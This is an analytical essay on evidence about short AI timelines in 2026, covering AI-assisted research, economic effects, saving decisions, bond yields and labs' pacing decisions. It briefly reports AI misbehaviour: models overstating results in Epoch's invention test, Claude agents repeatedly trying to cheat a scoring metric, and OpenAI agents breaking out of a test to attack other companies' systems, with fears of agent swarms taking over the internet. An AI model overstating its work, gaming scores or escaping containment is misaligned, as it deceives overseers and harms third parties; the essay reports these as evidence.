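Google's leaders sounded more excited than its report. In the week the report came out, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors and that Google was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of the laboratory in August, told the Financial Times that advances in self-improvement explained the faster pace of Google's models. He may have meant models that came after Argon, or he may count any help from AI as self-improvement, and the October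 report never denied that AI helped. *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (Mint, 2026) and *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) both describe the interview, but neither includes a measurement, so it's hard to treat his remarks as a correction to the report.

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The pre-training researchers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every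 central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described ideas that had emerged in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said his main idea had worked well only after the agent suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern the step that sceptics thought AI would find hardest.

### Tests of invention

Epoch AI tested that step directly in an experiment it reported in October 2026. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already come across the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of invention.

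A July study by Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues used vaguer questions. They gave an agent six days to work on the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers, then asked the original authors to review the resulting papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of changing course. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and that the agents had spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The study also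 covered only two papers, and the models have improved since.

Agents do far better when they have a score to raise. In an Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one. A score of 1 meant that the stronger model reached its full ability. Two human researchers had scored 0.23 after a week, and the agents reached 0.97 in another five days. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that when Anthropic applied the winning method to one of its production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents had also repeatedly tried to cheat the scoring.

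The forecasters who expected AI to become a powerful research assistant by 2026 were right, while those who expected it to be a researcher by then were too early. How early they were may soon be clear. In a survey by the consultancy Gladstone AI for an October report, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to 12 months.

### What has reached the economy

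Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

AI companies' revenue can exceed every forecast without showing up in these figures. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of the American economy, which is a little over $30 trillion a year, and if revenue tripled again it would be only about 1%. Some of that revenue also comes from customers abroad, and some of it replaces other spending.

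You'd expect to see an effect first in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, three economists who studied programmers in 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. At a firm that had ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI, He and colleagues found that the number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later undid didn't rise. Both results fit Narayanan's view that people keep doing the work between tasks, such as deciding what to build. Anthropic accepts that its eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

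The effect on jobs is less clear. Semafor cites a Stanford analysis in which employment among younger software developers had fallen 20% from its peak in late 2022. The fall started well before AI agents could do much of their work, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. AI has probably contributed since, but the 20% figure doesn't isolate its effect.

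Advocates of slow diffusion can fairly claim these results as a success, but the results don't refute short timelines. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 quite possible, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and so far he and the economists have both been right about that.

### From test scores to a date for AGI

People who were right about FrontierMath have earned only a little trust about AGI. A test needs answers that someone can check, and companies also need checkable answers to train a model by reinforcement learning. AI therefore improves fastest on the abilities that are easiest to measure, and the forecasts that people can score first are mostly about those abilities. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models beat people on a test of reading comprehension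 by 2018, when they were still useless for most work.

Suppose you think three views are equally likely. On the first, all of AI's abilities advance together and AGI arrives by 2030. On the second, AI advances quickly on checkable problems but lags on the rest, so AGI comes much later. On the third, progress is about to stall. You then learn that AI has passed 90% on FrontierMath before the end of 2026, which had a 40% chance under the first view, 30% under the second and 2% under the third. Your probability should rise from 33% to 56% for the first view and to 42% for the second, and fall to 3% for the third. These numbers are invented, but the real evidence works in much the same way. It is strong evidence against the view that AI progress had stalled, but it barely helps to choose between Kokotajlo and Narayanan.

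Some people argue, reasonably, that as AI improves at the abilities we can measure, it will improve at the others too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a common view that once AI can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for jobs lasting weeks, it should also manage jobs lasting months. If so, the length of task it can handle would start to grow much faster. But the agents that ran experiments for six days couldn't tell when an idea had failed, which is evidence against this view, at least for last summer's models.

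A run of good forecasts can also come from always predicting fast progress, which AI has made since 2024. Company leaders expected fast progress before it sped up, and Musk expected it in 2019, when he was wrong. To show that they can tell fast progress from slow, they would need to forecast a disappointment, or at least set a date for something harder than passing a test. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI comes due in early 2027, the Gladstone respondents' forecast of self-improvement by October 2027, and OpenAI's forecast of an automated AI researcher in March 2028.

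## How do people who expect rapid change alter their own lives and investments?

People who take these forecasts seriously have to choose a career and decide how much to save before the forecast dates arrive. The large surveys of AI expectations mostly asked people what they think will happen, not what they have done about it, so nearly all the evidence on personal decisions comes from interviews. Journalists look for people who have done something striking, so they are unlikely to feature an engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and still pays into her pension, though there may be thousands like her.

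### Leaving university

Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Joshua Clymer, who took a gap year from Columbia University to work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and didn't expect to go back. After seeing GPT-4, he told a former classmate that there would be no computer science job waiting for him. Clymer wanted to work on AI safety while the job still existed and he could still help prevent a catastrophe. A colleague had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so fast.

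Clymer thought AI would very likely replace most jobs within two decades. On that timeline, a degree that takes two more years to finish could still be useful for the following eighteen. His decision makes more sense as a judgement about when his work would matter most. A gap year does fairly little harm if that judgement is wrong, since students can usually return. Everyone Marketplace interviewed accepted that they might be mistaken.

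There is better evidence on how people plan when they expect a short future for other reasons. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reviewed it in early 2023 as part of an argument mainly about interest rates. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Clymer similarly said he felt as if a doctor had given him a diagnosis, but a genetic test is far more reliable than any forecast of AGI.

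### Should you save more or less?

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, hasn't paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account, for about ten years. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next ten years at more than 50%, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. In January 2026 Elon Musk also suggested that people needn't worry about saving for retirement, but because AI and robots could make goods so plentiful within 10 to 20 years. Business Insider then asked specialists in personal finance and AI, who advised people to keep saving, according to Мой ГОРОД's *«Все погибнут»: эксперт по безопасности ИИ рассказал шокирующую правду об угрозе человечеству*.

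Soares stopped contributing to his savings in about 2016, when AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. Someone who had instead contributed $10,000 a year since then and earned 7% a year would now have about $138,000.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace in 2023 that he wasn't paying into his 401(k). He wanted quick access to his money in a war or some other disaster involving AI, and early withdrawals from a retirement account usually carry a penalty. That is a reason to save in a different account rather than to stop saving. Two years later he told The Atlantic that he didn't expect humanity to be around by the time he retired, Tangermann reports in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*.

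Sharon Korinek told Marketplace that her normally frugal family was taking an extra, very expensive holiday. She and her husband Anton, the University of Virginia economist whose AGI scenarios reach 18% growth, were saving nothing for college because they didn't expect their children to go. The children were eight and six, so it won't be clear until the 2030s whether they needed the savings.

People who expect AI to take their wages have the opposite problem, because they need to save while they still have an income. Suppose a woman earns $100,000 a year and expects to work for ten more years, then live on her savings for another ten. The table shows how much she should save each working year, ignoring interest and assuming that doubling her spending is worth the same to her however rich she is.

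| What she expects | Saving per year |
|---|---|
| An ordinary career and retirement | $50,000 |
| A 50% chance of extinction before she retires | $33,000 |
| A 50% chance that AI gives her $300,000 a year in retirement | $36,000 |
| No more wages after five years | $75,000 |

People who expect extinction and people who expect abundance both have reason to save almost nothing, so Soares and Musk can agree about retirement accounts while disagreeing about the future. But a 50% chance of either outcome doesn't justify a worker saving nothing, because she will badly need the money if life carries on as usual. To stop saving altogether, she would have to be nearly certain that life won't carry on as usual and that she won't need the money, or have something to spend it on now that matters much more to her than a comfortable old age. If she thinks she could also lose her wages, that possibility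 should weigh heavily in her decision, because her savings would be worth the most to her then.

### Staying or resigning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pre-training research. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He told The Wall Street Journal that the industry was on course for some of the most aggressive scenarios and that events could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to a summary of the interview by the Greek news site Reporter. He said many of his colleagues in the industry were using words such as "crunchtime" and "endgame". He considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but no longer believed that any company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention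 or a coordinated slowdown.

That last belief probably explains his resignation better than his timeline does. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon, but Hubinger didn't resign. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he thinks present models pose little risk and the danger comes from later ones. Someone who believes that might stay because he expects his work to make the later models safer, or leave because he expects it to make them arrive sooner.

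Anthropic's founders faced a similar choice at OpenAI. Nolan reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and that they set up Anthropic in 2021 to make AI firms compete on safety. Coxon joined Anthropic and came to think that competition makes compromises on safety inevitable.

Others inside and outside the companies responded to Coxon. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jonathan Richard Schwarz had left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies because of the amount of power these companies are gathering. Someone who expects transformative AI much later could share that concern. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes and that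 no single company or country could solve the problem.

Coxon acknowledged that his departure wouldn't slow the race by itself. In November he spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Reporter describes his resignation as one of the first from Anthropic over AI safety, although a safety researcher had left earlier in the year to take up poetry, warning that the world was in danger. Such resignations are rare in a company with thousands of employees. Most of them seem to expect astonishing things from AI by 2030, which gives those who are hopeful about the result a reason to stay.

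### Interest rates as a test of belief

Interviews provide little evidence of what most investors expect, but interest rates might provide more. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise. People who expect to be dead in ten years also have little reason to save. Chow and colleagues therefore argued that short timelines imply high long-term interest rates, whether people expect AI to make them rich or kill them. They developed the argument further in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

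The rule behind it is *r* = *ρ* + *θg*. Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and *ρ* is impatience, including the chance of dying before spending the money. The factor *θ* is how strongly people want to move spending from rich years to poor ones, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption, which is roughly that of the economy.

Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1. If people expect steady growth of 2%, the real interest rate should be 3%. The median American's answers to Anthropic's survey imply growth of 5.4% in 2030. If people expected steady growth at that rate, the real interest rate should be 6.4%. The median employee's answers imply growth of 17.1%, for which the real interest rate should be 18.1%.

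TIPS are American government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure the real interest rate fairly directly. On 23 November 2026, the yields were 2.58% for five-year bonds, 2.78% for ten-year bonds and 3.19% for thirty-year bonds, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German finance site. All three are close to the rate expected with ordinary economic growth.

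The survey figures, though, are for growth in 2030 alone, while the yield on a ten-year bond bought now depends on average growth until 2036. Comparing 2.78% directly with 18.1% would therefore be a mistake. If growth were 17.1% in 2030 and 2% in the other nine years, the average would be 3.5% and the rate 4.5%. The table compares this one-year boom with one that starts in 2030 and continues.

| Growth in 2030 | Rate if growth were always this high | Ten-year rate if only 2030 is exceptional | Ten-year rate if growth stays this high until 2036 |
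|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5.4% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| 17.1% | 18.1% | 4.5% | 13.6% |

Investors may also think a boom is possible without expecting one. Suppose they give a one-in-ten chance to 17.1% growth from 2030 to 2036, and otherwise expect 2%. An extra dollar is worth less to people who have become rich, so the boom affects rates less than its probability suggests, and the ten-year rate rises by only about two-thirds of a percentage point. Present yields are strong evidence that most investors don't expect a long boom on the scale the staff's answers imply, but they are much weaker evidence against investors seeing a modest chance of one, especially since the values of *ρ* and *θ* are guesses.

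### Why yields have risen anyway

The 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea of transformative AI within ten years. The 30-year rate has since doubled, and the ten-year rate rose by about a percentage point in the year to November 2026. If higher growth expectations explained all of the ten-year rise, investors would have raised their growth forecasts by about a percentage point.

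Most observers give other reasons for the year's rise in yields. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes it mostly to an inflation shock. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, points to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. A company's borrowing to build data centres can push rates up even if its lenders have no opinion about AGI.

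Strategists at the bank ING tried to separate these causes. They attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and roughly 70% of that fifth, or about 14% of the total rise, to expectations of faster growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. ING used yields that were not adjusted for inflation, so its estimate is only a rough guide, but 14% of a one-point rise would mean that investors had raised their growth forecasts by about 0.14 percentage points.

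Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that AI explains even that much. In the first week of November, AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, but long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks concludes that government deficits are keeping yields high. One week is little evidence, and investors could have expected stricter permits without changing their minds about growth in the 2030s. But real yields can be high for reasons other than AI. The ten-year real rate reached 4.41% in January 2000, when few investors can have been thinking about AGI.

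Some people in the bond market don't consider the most extreme outcomes relevant to their work. After Amodei called in September for a slowdown in AI development, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* advised bond investors to worry about inflation and government debt first.

### When a new model comes out

A more direct test is how bond yields change when investors learn something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later. They should have risen if the new models had made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

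Plenty of other news affected bonds in those years, so the two economists repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, the fall was larger than chance would easily produce, even after they corrected for testing many kinds of bond (p = 0.039), but over a window twice as long it wasn't (p = 0.132). The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasters moving their AGI date closer.

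With *θ* at 2, the fall in yields would mean that the average release lowered investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it could mean that the release lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. You wouldn't expect investors to draw either conclusion from a better model.

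Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study to more open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around 24 closed releases but rose by about as much around 23 open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. AGI forecasts moved similarly around both kinds of release. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that coincided with earlier AGI forecasts and those that coincided with later ones. Investors may expect open and closed models to spread the gains differently. But the pattern could also come from other news that arrived at the same time, and the reported effects look too large. Björkegren calculates that, on the earlier version's estimates, the 2023 and 2024 releases together would have lowered long-term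 yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%.

If the fall in yields around closed releases is real, good news about AI may have caused it in several ways. Workers who fear for their wages may save more and put the money into safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending doesn't. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion. If they are right, falling yields could mean that investors expect more growth from AI. Björkegren found similar movements in company bonds, which the tax argument doesn't cover, but company bonds tend to follow government bonds.

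Fear of losing wages could also push interest rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world in which the households that are richest when AI arrives control most of the AI labour. Everyone therefore wants to own capital beforehand and will lend only at a high rate. One-year interest rates reach 10–16% in the main scenarios, compared with about 3% without this competition.

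Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect of economic growth on interest rates depends on what the growth provides. If you expect to have twice as many of the same clothes, you have little reason to save for them. But if you expect AI to produce a treatment that adds ten healthy years to your life, you may well save to afford it. Growth of the second kind could be rapid without raising interest rates much.

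Low yields are weaker evidence against short timelines than they seemed in 2023, because economists no longer agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower them. A long boom with growth of 17% a year would probably raise yields despite all of these complications, but a smaller acceleration might not.

### Betting on short timelines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the best-known bet on AGI arriving soon. He argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, then started a hedge fund of the same name. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year, when shares in large American companies returned about 6%. The fund invested in chipmakers, power companies and other businesses that benefit from AI, and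 made smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind.

Those returns are poor evidence about 2027, because shares in chipmakers and power companies rise when AI firms build more data centres, whether or not AGI follows. Many investors who expected an ordinary technology boom bought the same shares. Chow and colleagues also consider share prices a bad guide to timelines. Share prices can reflect hopes of profit but not the fear of extinction, since shareholders would not survive to collect any gains. Expecting a boom should also raise interest rates, which makes profits in the distant future worth less today.

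Even someone who dreads AI can use shares in AI companies as a form of insurance. If AI takes an accountant's job, those shares will probably have done well. An Anthropic employee faces the opposite risk, because her salary and her company shares could both suffer if AI does worse than expected. She would be safer keeping her other savings out of AI shares.

Chow and colleagues suggested a different approach for people who thought investors were wrong to dismiss short timelines: borrow while real rates were low, or bet that they would rise. The bet on rising rates has done well since the end of 2022. A bond that pays a fixed real sum in 30 years costs over a third less at a yield of 3.19% than at 1.6%. But inflation and government borrowing seem to explain most of the rise, so anyone who made that bet because of AI probably gained mainly for other reasons.

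## How do these expectations shape what companies and governments do?

Companies and governments have to act before anyone knows whether short timelines are right. The belief that powerful AI is near has led some to race and others to call for a slowdown, and in 2026 Anthropic did both within a few months. People also cite this belief to support policies they already wanted. A rough test of whether the belief drove a decision is whether someone who expected AGI in 2060 would have made the same one.

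### The argument for racing

Whoever builds powerful AI first may have a large say in what happens next. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from February 2025, Amodei compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, each as good as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. A government with such a country in its data centres would gain in science, economic growth, intelligence and defence. A company that expects somebody to build the technology within a few years, and thinks itself more careful than its rivals, can reason that the people who worry about the technology should be the ones to build it.

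This argument depends on how much a company's racing speeds up everyone else. Nobody knows the real risks, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company gets there first and 20% if a careless one does. If racing raises the careful company's chance of being first from 30% to 50%, the overall risk falls from 17% to 15%. But if its racing also makes everyone hurry, and having less time adds three percentage points to both risks, the overall risk rises to 18% and the careful company should have held back.

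Amodei answers that a leading company can also pull its rivals towards better behaviour. When recruits choose Anthropic over other companies, he asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he says the companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also encouraging its rivals to race, and that a company in second place can set a good example too.

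Racing takes an enormous amount of computing power. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however well its business does. Contracts that it can still cancel or is only planning could nearly double that total. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion, presumably including those contracts. Even this larger total is below the $1 trillion in firm commitments that Truthdig gave.

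The $417 billion in spending equals nearly 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its sales rate in the first half of 2026, or a little over six years at its third-quarter sales of $16.8 billion. An investor who expected only a very successful software business could therefore have approved the spending, so it is only weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI soon.

Low spending would also be weak evidence against these expectations. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic was investing less than its chief executive's forecasts seemed to justify, and with good reason. A company with revenue of $10 billion might expect ten times as much next year and order $80 billion of computing. If the boom comes a year late and revenue only triples, the company will owe $50 billion more than it takes in and could go bankrupt, even though its forecast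 about AI was nearly right.

Anthropic's research plans are better evidence that these expectations shape what companies do. According to Mowshowitz, the company's October 2026 filing to go public put "closing the loop", its term for AI that improves AI, at the core of its business plan, and the company claimed it would lose to its rivals without it. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 would still buy coding tools, but wouldn't make a company depend on AI that improves AI.

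### The argument for slowing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the opposite case in September, also because he thought powerful AI was close. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies' systems. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

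Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens and try to fix it. He believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe, not to stop training them.

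A company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem using a standard puzzle from game theory. Each company would rather have everyone slow down than nobody, but it gains by continuing regardless of what its rivals do. Short timelines make this worse, because a company can recover from losing a few months if AGI is decades away but may never catch up if it is only two years away.

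The usual solution is a promise that applies only if others keep it too, which requires a way to check. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic immediately committed to this. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. The third is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, and that Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Mowshowitz later wrote that neither company's evaluators had received the full access promised, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

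Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a slowdown of a year or two would be far too short, because he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect that making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a slowdown of many years would need China's agreement. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. But it accepts part of the argument for racing. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

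### "Pacing the Frontier"

Amodei took his title from a letter that employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when anyone in a given country, or in the world, develops AI above a certain level. The signatories wanted the ability to do this but didn't say it was time to use it.

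SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories to the letter on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so nearly a quarter signed anonymously. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and it later passed 1,300. Amodei signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

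Expectations about timelines clearly drove this letter. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, find three unstated claims in it: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. Without the first claim, there would have been little reason to write the letter in 2026, although the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, must have encouraged people to sign.

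But signing the letter required little sacrifice. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects the objections that followed within two days. Critics called the letter virtue signalling and naive about China, and suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. They also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to halt work that the companies could halt themselves. No company would stop alone because of the prisoner's dilemma, but that doesn't explain why the companies had made so few promises to stop if the others did.

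Fudan University describes a proposal for frontier companies in several countries to pause together, under the same conditions and with effective verification, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone safer. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, dismisses a similar pledge Anthropic made in June, arguing that the company would never have to keep it because at least one rival was sure to refuse.

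### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, without waiting for anyone else, had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

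Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they suspect their model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and will presumably benefit the model that starts training in January. Lifland is also measuring when anybody builds a dangerous model, while Amodei is measuring Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The delay may erase a good part of that lead, but it hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous model, because OpenAI is still working.

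The announcement also included a measure that sounds smaller but might have a larger effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that if this rule stayed in force until AI could do nearly all white-collar work, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. If that requirement started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

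Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* had already reported the delay in October, citing the company's filing, in which Anthropic said it wanted stronger protection against the theft of its weights and intellectual property. A company worth about a trillion dollars would want that protection regardless of what it believed about AGI. Meanwhile, two new models came out ten days before the shares began trading.

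Other parts of the announcement are harder to explain if Anthropic doesn't expect transformative AI soon. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. That is a small share of its technical staff, but it included some senior team leaders. The 14-day rule would be pointless if new models didn't speed up research. Expectations of transformative AI soon probably drove these two measures, whereas the delay also has at least one ordinary commercial motive.

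WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day. Some funds had to buy them at the close because of a change to a stock index, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay.

Companies had slowed down before in response to models they already had, rather than to forecasts. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training. In February 2025 Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its safety team feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and released it after nearly a week of tests showed it wasn't that capable.

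### Fewer junior jobs

If a company expects AI to do its engineers' work soon, it should hesitate to hire more of them. In March 2025, Amodei told his staff that AI might soon automate most technical tasks and that Anthropic might hire more slowly to avoid layoffs later, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic is hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Since early 2025, they have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical employees. But the company also tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Technical staff went from 61% to 56% of the company over roughly the same period, so their number must have grown about 2.75 times.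 Even if the whole fall in the junior share of technical employees happened in that year, Anthropic would have ended it with about 80% more junior technical employees than it started with.

The timing suggests that managers were responding to what Claude could already do. Financial Express reports that talk of needing fewer junior engineers began in January 2026, as teams came to rely on Claude to write code and find bugs. By April, it reports, those teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers told the company that AI had made them cut back on hiring, but most reported no such effect. A young, well-funded company may also come to prefer experienced people for other reasons.

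Managers now also put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Employees get more output from their AI agents than they can read. Reading it all would take even non-technical staff half the working week.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian report that researchers questioned Anthropic's motives for the study because the company published it shortly before selling shares. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the study's hiring figures are less flattering to Anthropic than its productivity figures, and a company that only wanted to promote itself could have left out the hiring figures.

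### What governments have done

Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Trump's answer sums up the argument for racing, but it doesn't show whether he expects AGI soon, because a president who saw AI as a valuable industry like any other could have said the same.

President Trump's advisers had earlier rejected the builders' expectations. In October 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Jack Clark of Anthropic of scaring people to get regulations that would suit Anthropic. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Sacks as believing that AI was improving gradually and that predictions of catastrophe had turned out wrong. Sacks's opposition to regulation and Clark's support for it both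 followed from their timelines.

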